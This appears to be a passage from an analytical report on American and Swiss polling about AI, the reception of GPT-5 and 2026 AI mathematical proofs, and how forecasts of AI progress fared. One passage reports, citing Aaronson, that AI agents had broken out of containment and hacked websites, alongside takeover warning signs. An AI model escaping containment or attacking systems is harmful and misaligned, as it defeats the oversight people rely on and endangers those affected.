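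The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC polled 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Another 27% thought the pace was about right, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted the government to protect workers.

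In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% of respondents were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned). In their daily lives, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good and 34% expected more good than harm.

Pew Research Center surveyed 5,273 American adults from 12 to 18 October. *Americans' Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports that more people than before worried that AI was moving too fast. Many more also expected it to harm the environment and schools over the next 20 years, and young adults drove the increase.

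The 73% figure needs the most careful interpretation. Roser (2026) compares American surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* and takes the figure to mean that most Americans believe AI could threaten humanity's survival. That is a fair reading, but the figure doesn't show how likely they think this is or when they expect it. For example, someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could reasonably be very concerned.

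Small changes in a question's wording can also change the total a lot. In 2023, researchers asked Americans how concerned they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 51.5% were very or somewhat concerned. Far more things "could potentially threaten" survival than will end it, so the difference of more than 21 points does not show a rise in fear.

### How wording changes the figures

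Roser compared five surveys that recruited people at random. In every one, more Americans viewed AI negatively than positively, but the size of the gap depended on which answers people could choose from. In June 2026, Pew found that 52% were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life and 9% were more excited than concerned, a ratio of nearly six to one. In March, 55% of people in a Quinnipiac poll expected AI to do more harm than good and 34% expected the opposite, a ratio of about 1.6 to one.

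Much of the difference probably arises because Pew let people say they were equally concerned and excited, and 37% did. To match Quinnipiac's figures, about 25 of those 37 points would have to move to the positive side and only three to the negative side. The questions differ in other ways, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that many people in the middle group are not pessimists giving a polite answer.

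Strong feelings about AI are mostly negative too. In an October Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults, 17% called AI extremely bad for society and 2% called it extremely good.

Questions about the pace of AI have a similar problem. The 2023 figures below come from the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, described in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025). *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (RealClearPolling, 2026) reports the Fox News poll. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) gives Pew's results from a survey of 5,119 adults.

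| Survey | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIMS, May–July 2023 | 49% | 30% | 2.5% | 19% |
| Fox News, January 2026 | 59% | 33% | 6% | – |
| Pew, February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% | – |

Pew and AP-NORC found almost the same share of people who thought AI was moving too fast, but AP-NORC found more who were satisfied with the pace or wanted it to increase. People who aren't sure may give one of those answers if they have to choose. The table can't show how far opinion moved after 2023, because a different organisation chose the sample and wording each time. Pew's October survey is better evidence of an increase, since Pew could compare it with its own earlier results.

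The gap between the parties also depends on the question. Democrats were 22 points more likely than Republicans to tell AP-NORC that AI was developing too quickly, and 24 points more likely to tell YouGov that its risks were very serious. But the gap was only seven points on Pew's question about concern and excitement.

How pollsters recruit people also affects the results. Roser left out online polls that anyone can sign up for, because they can be very inaccurate. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but Pew found 3% when it asked its randomly recruited panel the same question. YouGov's members also sign themselves up, so its figures deserve somewhat less weight than the others, even though YouGov adjusts them to match the population.

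### Which answers have changed

Use of AI has changed the most. Gottfried and colleagues at Pew report that 49% of US adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in 2024. The share who used ChatGPT rose from 18% in 2023 to 44% in 2026. Pew changed its wording slightly in 2026, but that is unlikely to explain such large increases. Awareness has less room to grow, since 96% of people in a Swiss survey had already heard of ChatGPT by summer 2023.

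Expectations about when powerful AI will arrive are much harder to track. In the 2023 AIMS survey, the median American who thought AGI would ever exist expected it within two years, and expected both human-level AI and superintelligence within five. LEAP's public participants, however, did not expect AI to complete most day-long software tasks until 2037. These forecasts conflict, since AGI should be able to complete such tasks. The two groups were different, but the size of the conflict suggests that many respondents don't connect the term "AGI" with any particular ability. We can learn little from answers to such questions about how the public interprets a new benchmark score.

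Opinions about benefit and harm have a clearer history, because Pew has asked about concern and excitement six times. The table, from Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, gives the percentage who were more concerned than excited:

| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
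| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Concern rose by 14 points between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Three years later, after AI had advanced from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the overall figure was the same as in 2023.

Overall concern held steady between 2023 and 2026, but it rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. A national average can therefore stay steady even when different groups are reacting to AI in different ways.

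Pew's question also doesn't measure how strongly a person feels, so someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is terrified in 2026 gives the same answer both times. And because the question is about the use of AI in daily life, a person could be astonished by a new model and still have no reason to change her answer.

More recently, the share of adults who thought AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in June 2026. Among adults under 30, it rose from 61% to 73%.

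Support for government action was high from the start. In the 2023 AIMS survey, 71% supported regulation to slow AI development and 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. In Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. These are different proposals, so the figures don't show that support grew. Even people who follow AI closely had underestimated public support for restrictions. Before the first AIMS survey in 2021, the median participant on a forecasting website predicted that 24% of Americans would support a ban on sentient AI, meaning AI that can feel happiness or suffering, but 58% did.

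Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% of respondents had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. Democrats had become more sceptical than Republicans, reversing the earlier pattern. A Republican president had taken office in between, so the shift probably reflects who runs the government at least as much as what AI models can do.

### Surveys from before and after ChatGPT

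Concern about AI jumped after 2022, perhaps because ChatGPT frightened people. Two research teams had asked detailed questions about AI before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and repeated them afterwards.

*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,514 adults in Switzerland in January and February 2022 and 1,488 in July and August 2023. The study set quotas for age, gender and language region, and weighted the answers to match the population on these, education and politics. Participants judged whether it would be acceptable for AI to make seven kinds of decision, including detecting fake news, granting loans, diagnosing patients, choosing job applicants to interview and releasing prisoners.

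The share of answers that called AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 24% to 30%, averaged over the seven decisions. Acceptance fell significantly for at least four of them. Participants also chose how much control people should keep, and the share who wanted humans to decide without any AI rose from 18% to 26%. Most still preferred some combination of humans and AI, though this share fell from 72% to 67%.

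The Swiss team had told everyone to think of existing systems and their obvious successors, and to ignore films such as *Terminator*. If the instruction worked, fear of superintelligence can't explain much of the change. Baumann and colleagues doubt that it worked for everyone, because some people may have kept their own idea of what AI is.

The AIMS researchers surveyed 1,232 Americans in November and December 2021 and another 1,169 in April and May 2023. They recruited people through commercial survey panels and weighted the results to match the census. Agreement that AI may be harmful rose in each of three versions of the question:

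| AI may be harmful to | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| "me personally" | 50.7% | 58.7% |
| People in the USA | 64.5% | 70.4% |
| Future generations | 69.2% | 74.7% |

In the AIMS survey, support for a ban on sentient AI rose from 58% to 62%, but the increase was no longer significant after Anthis and colleagues corrected for the number of questions they tested. The clearest change was therefore in the harm people expected, with weaker evidence for a change in the policies they wanted.

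The Swiss and American results agree with Pew's, even though the three teams used different questions and samples, so attitudes probably did become more negative. The results don't show why, because a great deal happened in the 17 months or so between the two rounds of each study. A Google engineer announced that his company's chatbot was sentient and lost his job, image generators became popular, and a widely read open letter called for a six-month pause in advanced AI development. Baumann and colleagues found that the share of Swiss news articles about AI tripled during the boom, and they suspect that stories about bias and invented facts made people more sceptical. But they did not analyse those stories or compare people who had read them with people who hadn't, and they say their study cannot show what caused the change.

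### Why it is hard to isolate the effect of one release

To run an event study of public opinion, researchers would need to ask the same question every few days before and after an unexpected release. They could also randomly assign people to read about either a new model or something else. This experiment would give better evidence that the news caused a change in opinion, although opinions measured minutes after reading might not last. Neither the Swiss team nor the AIMS team used either design.

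Quinnipiac asked people in March and again in September 2026 whether AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. Between the two polls, Anthropic announced that Mythos was too dangerous to release broadly, the US government forced two models off the market, and AI leaders called for a slowdown. The share who expected more harm than good went from 55% to 53%, a difference that sampling error could easily explain, so the alarming news had no visible net effect on this answer.

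Pew's finding that views became more negative during 2026 doesn't necessarily contradict this. People may have grown more worried about the pace of AI and its effects on the environment and schools without changing their minds about its effects on their own daily lives. The worries about the environment and schools may also come from things other than news of AI capabilities, such as new data centres and students using chatbots for homework.

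Layoffs are another likely influence. The Next Web (2026) reports that Meta and Microsoft cut a combined 23,000 jobs on one day in April, and that both cited their investment in AI. That news could make workers fear AI even if they learn nothing about what the models can do. Concern has also kept rising among adults under 30 while levelling off or falling among older people, and employment has lagged among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. This suggests a link, but Pew's data can't show whether the young adults who became more worried were the ones who had trouble finding work.

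### Differences between and within countries

American polls are a poor guide to opinion elsewhere, and even comparisons between two European countries can mislead. Baumann and colleagues contrast their Swiss results with an earlier British survey, in which people thought the benefits of AI outweighed their concerns. Differences between the surveys could explain this contrast, even if the British are no more relaxed about AI than the Swiss. The British survey was done before the boom in generative AI and covered a wider range of uses, including virtual assistants, while the Swiss survey covered only decisions with serious consequences for someone.

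Differences within Switzerland are more informative, because everyone answered the same questions at the same time. French speakers accepted AI less than German speakers did, and their acceptance of AI in medicine fell significantly between the two surveys. Baumann and colleagues suggest that French- and German-language media may have covered AI differently. If so, the same new model could affect opinion differently in the two language regions.

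Attitudes also depended heavily on the task. About 40% of Swiss participants fully accepted AI that detected fake news, but only about 3% would let AI decide, without human oversight, whether to stop a patient's treatment. They accepted AI more readily for diagnosing illness than for selecting job applicants, although the EU's AI Act classes both uses as high-risk.

### The case for caution about control and cost

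Many objections to AI make sense only if it works well, though forecasters sometimes assume that people who oppose AI doubt that it works. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, fears for his job because he expects self-driving trucks to succeed. He told the Associated Press that he could imagine them running up and down the motorway day and night.

Suppose AI brings a country gains worth 100 and losses worth 50, and a driver receives 2 of the gains and bears 5 of the losses, leaving him worse off by 3. If AI becomes twice as capable and every figure doubles, the country's net gain rises from 50 to 100, while his net loss rises from 3 to 6. Good news about capabilities therefore gives him a stronger reason to want a slowdown, even if he fully believes it. He might change his mind if the government shared the gains with people who lost work.

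The polls provide much evidence for this kind of objection. In September, 52% of Americans told Quinnipiac that they were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more worried about AI agents acting on their own. Only 24% had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies. When AP-NORC asked which party would handle AI better, 39% trusted neither. RealClearPolling also reports a poll in which 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, ahead of power cuts (24%) and job losses (21%). People who trust neither the companies nor the politicians have good reason to worry more as models become more powerful.

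People are also more willing to accept AI if somebody checks its work. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports a June Pew survey of 3,488 adults. Respondents were generally open to AI doing administrative and medical tasks but largely wanted a human to review the results. They were most open to AI translating for patients and least open to AI deciding insurance claims, where an insurer could save money at the patient's expense. Even so, 60% felt uncomfortable with AI involvement in tasks such as diagnosis and treatment.

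A weakness of these polls is that most respondents did not have to choose between things they value. Quinnipiac mentioned slower development as the tradeoff for safety standards, but most Americans already think AI is developing too fast, so for them a slowdown is hardly a loss. Support might be lower if the question mentioned delayed medical treatments or higher taxes. AP-NORC's respondents could likewise call every goal important without choosing between them. About half rated technological innovation extremely or very important, and slightly fewer said the same of competing with China.

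### Whether people are simply uninformed

The public is much less optimistic about AI than experts are. In a 2024 Pew survey cited by The Next Web, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Some of the public's other answers are hard to defend. In the AIMS survey from spring 2023, 19% of Americans thought that some existing AI was already sentient. In another AIMS survey that year, 48% agreed that AI was likely to cause human extinction and 57% agreed that humanity would be able to control powerful AI, so at least 5% agreed with both statements.

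But people who are confused about AI can still have reasonable worries about it. AI experts know more than other people about what models can do, but they have no comparable advantage in predicting whether employers will share the profits or governments will enforce safety rules. Many experts also earn their living from AI. The public's expectations about jobs are similar in direction to those of the economists in the Chicago Fed survey, who expected rapid AI progress to reduce the share of adults in the labour force.

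Inexperience with AI seems unlikely to be the main reason people worry about it. Adults under 50 are twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT, yet in February 2026 the youngest adults were the most pessimistic. Among those under 30, 48% expected AI to have a negative effect on society, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over. However, the young people who worry may not be the ones who use AI most.

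People can also like a product and still worry about its effects. Gottfried and colleagues found that 30% of adults thought chatbots helped their productivity and 5% thought they hurt it. People were more hopeful about their own lives than about society. 23% expected AI to affect them positively over the next 20 years, and 16% expected it to be good for society.

The Swiss survey gives some support to the charge that the public reacts out of ignorance. University graduates accepted AI about as much in 2023 as in 2022, while people with less education became more critical. Yet participants' digital skills, measured by how well they said they understood terms such as "phishing" and "cache", did not reliably predict their overall acceptance of AI in either year. Education also affects people's jobs and incomes. Graduates' views may have changed less because they understood AI better, or because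 they expected to gain from it.

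## Two announcements and their conflicting readings

People who follow AI closely often disagree about an announcement even after reading the same results. They may dispute what happened, have expected different things, or draw different conclusions from the same surprise. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, disappointed many of them. AI's mathematical proofs in autumn 2026 astonished most of them, but they disagreed about what the proofs meant for work outside mathematics.

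### What people expected of GPT-5

The name GPT-5 raised expectations. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, in *GPT-5*, recalls that GPT-3 improved on GPT-2 by being useful at all, and that GPT-4 could then pass a bar exam and help programmers. Anyone who extrapolated from these advances would have expected GPT-5 to do something equally new. In December 2024 OpenAI also demonstrated o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and it scored far better than people had anticipated. The version of o3 released later seemed underwhelming by comparison.

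OpenAI tried to lower expectations shortly before it released GPT-5. The company said that an experimental model had just reached gold-medal level on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, but that it did not plan to release anything that good at mathematics "for many months", according to a discussion on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. GPT-5 might therefore be well behind what OpenAI already had.

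GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes and more than doubled GPT-4's score on the AGI test by Hendrycks and colleagues.

Gary Marcus, who has long argued that larger language models alone won't lead to AGI, called GPT-5 overdue, overhyped and underwhelming. Cal Newport asked in the New Yorker whether AI might not get much better than it was. Wildeford's subtitle called GPT-5 "a small step for intelligence, a giant leap for normal people". Both parts can be true, because hardly any of ChatGPT's free users had been using its reasoning models. Someone who had never tried o3 could notice a much larger improvement than a forecaster who had used it for months.

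### Greenblatt's revision

Greenblatt had seen reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025. Companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from those that succeed. He thought this, together with larger training runs, might produce a model with a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August. Such a model would also have come close to the maximum score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming problems, and scored perhaps 75% to 80% on Cybench, which tests cybersecurity skills.

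GPT-5's horizon was about 1.8 doublings short of eight hours. Horizons were doubling about every 135 days in 2025, so the model was roughly eight months behind the fast scenario.

GPT-5 was not behind the trend. Progress in 2025 was around 50% faster than the historical rate. The doubling time had been about 185 days in 2024 and about 210 days over the longer record. But Greenblatt thought the data were also consistent with a single jump when OpenAI released o3, followed by a return to something near the old pace. Several companies had by then trained models on a much larger scale than GPT-4, and none had produced a very large jump. He also guessed that GPT-5 was not built on a much better pretrained model, and he took this as some evidence that OpenAI expected weak returns from more pretraining, the first and most general stage of training.

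He then projected the trend forward, assuming that horizons would double every 170 days. This put a 50% horizon of two weeks around the start of 2028 and an 80% horizon of one month four years away. He thought automation might begin to speed up AI research substantially once AI reached that 80% horizon. Reaching it by the start of 2028 would require horizons to double every 96 days on average, and he gave this about a 25% chance.

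Even that level would leave a lot of work to automate. Greenblatt's median for the time between month-long tasks and the full automation of research engineering was about two years. The remaining step, from research engineering to all of AI research, might take between three months and a year and a half. The table shows how his forecast for full automation changed, with the middle and bottom rows calculated from the two dates he gave:

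| Full automation of AI research | At the start of 2025 | After GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 25% | 15% |
| From 2029 to the end of 2032 | 25% | 30% |
| Later or never | 50% | 55% |

He shifted half of the probability he removed from the years before 2029 to the four years after. His odds on automation before 2029 fell from 1:3 to 3:17, a likelihood ratio of about 0.53, which means he treated the year's evidence as roughly half as likely if automation was coming that soon as if it wasn't. This is a substantial revision, but far smaller than that of people who decided that AI had stopped improving.

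Some of the same evidence gave Greenblatt a reason to raise his forecast for 2033. Progress had stayed at or above the trend for a year, which made it less likely that AI had begun to level off soon after GPT-4. He accepted this argument but thought the missing jump outweighed it.

One reader asked whether Greenblatt was reading too much into a single model, since OpenAI might have wanted to match its competitors with the smallest model it could, or to avoid alarming the public. Greenblatt replied on the Redwood Research blog that most of his revision came from the whole year's evidence and that GPT-5 was only the occasion for writing it up. That is a good answer, because OpenAI's commercial reasons for one modest release can't easily explain why none of its rivals had made a large jump either.

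### How a model can match the trend and still disappoint

Suppose a forecaster thinks a new model has a 70% chance of staying on the trend, with a horizon of 2.3 hours, and a 30% chance of jumping to eight hours. Averaged in doublings, her expectation is about 3.3 hours. A horizon of 2.3 hours is the most likely result, but it would disappoint her because it rules out the jump. Another forecaster thinks the trend and a plateau at 1.5 hours are equally likely. The same result would be good news to him because it rules out the plateau.

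People therefore disagreed about GPT-5 mainly because they had expected different things. They could accept METR's measurement and still be disappointed by the model. They also disagreed about what the lack of a jump implied. Marcus took it as a sign that language models were reaching their limits, while Greenblatt still expected steady, fairly fast progress. Narayanan and Kapoor thought the release had no bearing on their theory.

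Between early 2025 and mid-October, Metaculus users' median forecast for the arrival of general AI shifted later by three and a half years. GPT-5 came out during that period, but so did a lot of other news, so comparing the two forecasts doesn't show how much of the shift, if any, was due to GPT-5.

### What AI proved in autumn 2026

Three results drew the most attention:

- **Navier–Stokes, 8 September.** An OpenAI model proved that the equations describing how fluids flow can break down in a finite time even if the fluid starts out smooth, at least when a smooth outside force acts on it.
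- **The Riemann hypothesis, 20 November.** Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved that the number of primes up to n never strays much further than √n from what a simple formula predicts.
- **VP ≠ VNP, 23 November.** Anthropic and OpenAI separately proved that the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square grid of numbers, requires more additions and multiplications than any polynomial in the size of the grid, unlike the similar-looking determinant.

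In between, on 6 October, OpenAI released 372 other results. They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that computers can't efficiently find even good approximate answers to many optimisation problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes that his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof of the conjecture for as long as he had known her. She found OpenAI's paper almost impossible to read without AI help and called its main construction "alien craziness".

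Few people had good grounds to doubt that the Riemann proof was correct. Alpöge released it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every logical step. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that by the next day he had compiled all 175,187 files and run a second, independently written checker without finding an error. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that nobody had yet needed to retract an AI result that came with a Lean certificate, although several without one had failed.

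The factual disputes were about credit. Aaronson (2026) notes in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and OpenAI give substantially different accounts of the work Buckmaster and Alpöge had done on Navier–Stokes. Both sides agree that the solution built on an approach by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge and Buckmaster also announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result of their own on the day of the Riemann announcement.

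How people divide the credit between Alpöge and Claude affects how much the result counts as evidence about AI, and therefore how much it changes their forecasts. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but argued that current AI could not have found it alone. He pointed out that an exceptional mathematician had guided the work, and argued that AGI would not have needed him. Alpöge's account partly supports this. He wrote that he chose the ideas to combine and led Claude to the right setting, but also that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

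Another result needed less guidance. On the day of the VP ≠ VNP proofs, three computer scientists posted a faster method for finding the shortest set of links that connects every point in a network, a problem open for decades. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes them as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra generated all the main ideas with minimal human help. This weakens the general claim that AI needs a brilliant guide, though not Marcus's claim about Riemann.

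### Mathematicians and the missing explanation

Many mathematicians cared more about whether anybody could learn from the proofs than whether they were correct. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), James Maynard of Oxford says it has been very difficult to extract any human understanding from OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes solution. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and argue that a proof must be intelligible and give people insight. By that standard, 17 million lines of Lean are not a proof. De Toffoli and Duede can still accept that the computer checks succeeded, because their disagreement is about what the word "proof" means.

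The complaint may also be temporary. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that experts did make sense of an earlier AI proof of a weaker form of the hypothesis, and that one of them called its implications "staggering". Within a week of Alpöge's announcement, other people had rewritten his proof in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). Readable explanations are taking longer. The second draft of Rubinstein's own guide is 265 pages long and still relies on 13 statements that it doesn't prove outright.

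In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Kit Yates (2026) doubts that the theorem will change many people's lives. The result surprised few experts, who had long believed it and had proved hundreds of results that assume it. Yet he suspects that November 2026 was mathematics' "Move 37", a reference to the 2016 move by the program AlphaGo that startled professional Go players. He argues that if AI can produce proofs in huge numbers, mathematics may no longer be limited by the production of proofs.

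So a number theorist could learn little about prime numbers from the announcement, while an AI forecaster learned a great deal about Claude. Reactions to VP ≠ VNP show the same split. The theorem is a simpler relative of P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems are much harder to solve than to check, and it raised Aaronson's confidence in that conjecture only from 95% to 96%. But a prediction market's implied odds that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% in about a week. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, called the jump an overreaction, though he thought 5% had been too low.

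### What the proofs imply for other work

The Riemann proof came earlier than forecasters expected. Mowshowitz reports that the Metaculus forecast for it was 2035 just before the announcement. People therefore disagreed less about the size of the surprise than they had over GPT-5, and more about what followed from it.

Mowshowitz quotes the most alarmed reading, from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Yudkowsky argues that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at any task whose results people can test conclusively, including making better AI. He compares the situation to a company producing uranium that is not yet pure enough for a weapon, with a process that may soon make it so.

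Marcus had raised the opposite possibility six weeks earlier in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026). He wrote that OpenAI's system might be a real step towards AGI, or might only exploit Lean and artificial training data in a field where a computer can check the answers. He complained that OpenAI had disclosed neither its procedure nor its failure rate, so nobody could tell which. The failure rate matters because solving 372 of 400 problems would be very different evidence from solving 372 of 40,000.

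The two men agree more than their tone suggests, because both link the success to checkable answers. They differ over how much important work has such answers. Parts of AI research do. A computer can measure whether a new algorithm trains a model faster, but it can't easily decide which question deserves a year of study. METR's November results fit this division, with strong performance on coding and weak performance on designing evaluations.

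According to VentureBeat, a physicist on OpenAI's reasoning team used GPT-6 Astra to write an 83-page paper, from the same weeks, that proposes a quantum theory of gravity. No program can certify that such a theory describes the real world, and physicists are still arguing about it. In *What The AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Means for Science*, a neuroscientist who writes as Neuroskeptic (2026) raises the same issue for fields that depend on experiments, where AI might suggest better hypotheses but somebody would still have to collect the data.

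Cost also limits what the proofs imply about ordinary jobs. The New York Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026) reports that OpenAI used 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours on Navier–Stokes. Aaronson estimates that the computing cost at least about $15 million. A company may pay that for a famous theorem, but not for a routine report. But the price could fall quickly, so the current cost is better evidence of how AI will affect jobs in 2026 than in 2030.

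The press offered readers both conclusions. NPR's headline said that humanity had learned nothing so far. VentureBeat wrote that AI had "clearly" crossed a threshold, but added that people still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. It also reported that on 25 November Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, had brought forward the AGI forecast he had held for nearly two decades. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) described a historic event for the whole world. *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (Forshaw, 2026) began with a narrower question, whether the Clay Mathematics Institute should pay its $1 million prize under rules from "a pre-AI era".

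### The argument over shifting milestones

Aaronson thinks many sceptics have avoided drawing any conclusion. He recalls that 20 years ago computer scientists dismissed fears of an AI takeover by saying that there would be warning signs first, such as AI agents breaking out of containment and hacking websites, or AI solving major mathematical problems, perhaps even one of the Clay Institute's Millennium Prize Problems. By September 2026 both had happened. He objects to a "shell game" in which people deny that each event was ever significant, then name something AI can't do yet as the real sign.

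He judges the news by imagining how he would have reacted to it in 2006. He would have agreed then that it looked like the beginning of a singularity, a period of runaway AI progress, so he thinks he must agree now to be honest.

The rules of probability support much of this complaint. Suppose that in 2006 a sceptic gave a 10% chance to AI transforming the world in her lifetime. She thought AI had a 90% chance of solving a Millennium problem if that transformation was coming, and a 10% chance if it wasn't. The likelihood ratio is 9, so the Navier–Stokes proof should raise her forecast to 50%. If she stays at 10%, she has in effect decided afterwards that such a proof was equally likely either way, and she should explain why.

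People sometimes have a good reason to stop treating a milestone as a sign of general ability, because they have learned how a machine can reach it without that ability. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, largely by searching through enormous numbers of positions, but it could do almost nothing else. Similarly, GPT-4's success on a bar exam didn't mean that it could do a lawyer's job.

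A revision of this kind is more convincing if it explains how the AI succeeded and predicts what the AI will do next. The explanation based on checkable answers does both. Marcus had also raised it in October, before the Riemann proof, so it wasn't invented to explain the proof away. But anyone who gives this explanation concedes much more than those who attributed Deep Blue's success to searching chess positions. That search helps only with chess, whereas a method that works wherever a computer can check the answer would cover much of programming and some of AI research.

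Yudkowsky adds that the Riemann hypothesis was the mathematical problem people had most often named in advance as a warning sign. Naming a problem in advance matters because a company can choose which successes to announce. If AI had a 1% chance of solving each of 300 famous problems, it would have about a 95% chance of solving at least one, but only a 1% chance of solving a particular one chosen beforehand. A success on a problem that people named years ago is therefore harder to dismiss as a lucky result picked from many attempts. But naming the problem early doesn't show that the ability extends beyond mathematics to tasks without a checker.

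People who expect fast progress can shift milestones too. The reader who suggested that OpenAI had held GPT-5 back for commercial reasons was explaining why a disappointing model shouldn't count. The explanation was plausible, because OpenAI had said it had a model that was better at mathematics, but the same explanation could excuse almost any weak release. Greenblatt, by contrast, had described what very fast progress would look like, and he lowered his forecast when it didn't appear.

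The same standard applies to Marcus's objections. He has argued that an AI with general intelligence would not have needed Alpöge, and that success in mathematics may not carry over to other fields. An AI proof of similar difficulty, produced without an expert's guidance, would answer the first objection. Comparable discoveries in a science where results can't be checked automatically would answer the second.

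## Whose forecasts matched what happened

A forecast with a number and a date makes it harder for forecasters to shift the milestone later. By late 2026, many such forecasts about AI had come due. Most groups had underestimated what AI would be able to do and what AI companies would earn, but forecasts of small effects on the wider economy proved accurate.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast AI progress through the end of the year. It recruited most of its 421 respondents through its newsletter and posts on X. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the respondents were mostly early in their careers and expected AI to advance quickly. Half of them thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Economists in the Chicago Fed survey gave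 a less demanding scenario for the same year only a 14% chance.

The table gives the group's median forecasts. On RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems, a score of 1 matches human experts. Annualised revenue is what a company would earn in a year at its current rate.

| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
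| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

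The benchmark forecasts were good on the whole, with errors in both directions. The worst was for Cybench, where the forecast was too low. Many respondents who explained their answers thought companies would hesitate to publish high scores on a test of hacking skills, so part of the error was in predicting what companies would publish, not what models could do. The forecast of 88% for SWE-bench Verified was too high. It was slightly above the share of problems that at least one of the models Epoch had tested had solved.

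Some respondents also gave an 80% interval, a range they thought 80% likely to contain the answer. Across all seven questions, about 77% of these intervals contained it, so as a group they judged their own uncertainty fairly accurately. The exception was revenue, where only 58% of the intervals contained the answer.

They did less well on questions about danger. AI Digest asked whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of the risks its models posed. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and OpenAI raised all three. By the Brier formula used in the Good Judgment tournament, these answers average 0.515, slightly worse than the 0.5 for answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to judge a group by. The figure for weapons was low because many respondents doubted that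 a model could help an expert invent a new kind of threat. But OpenAI's criteria also allowed a higher rating if a model gave meaningful help to someone with basic training, and GPT-5.2 seems to have met that condition.

### Benchmark scores in 2026

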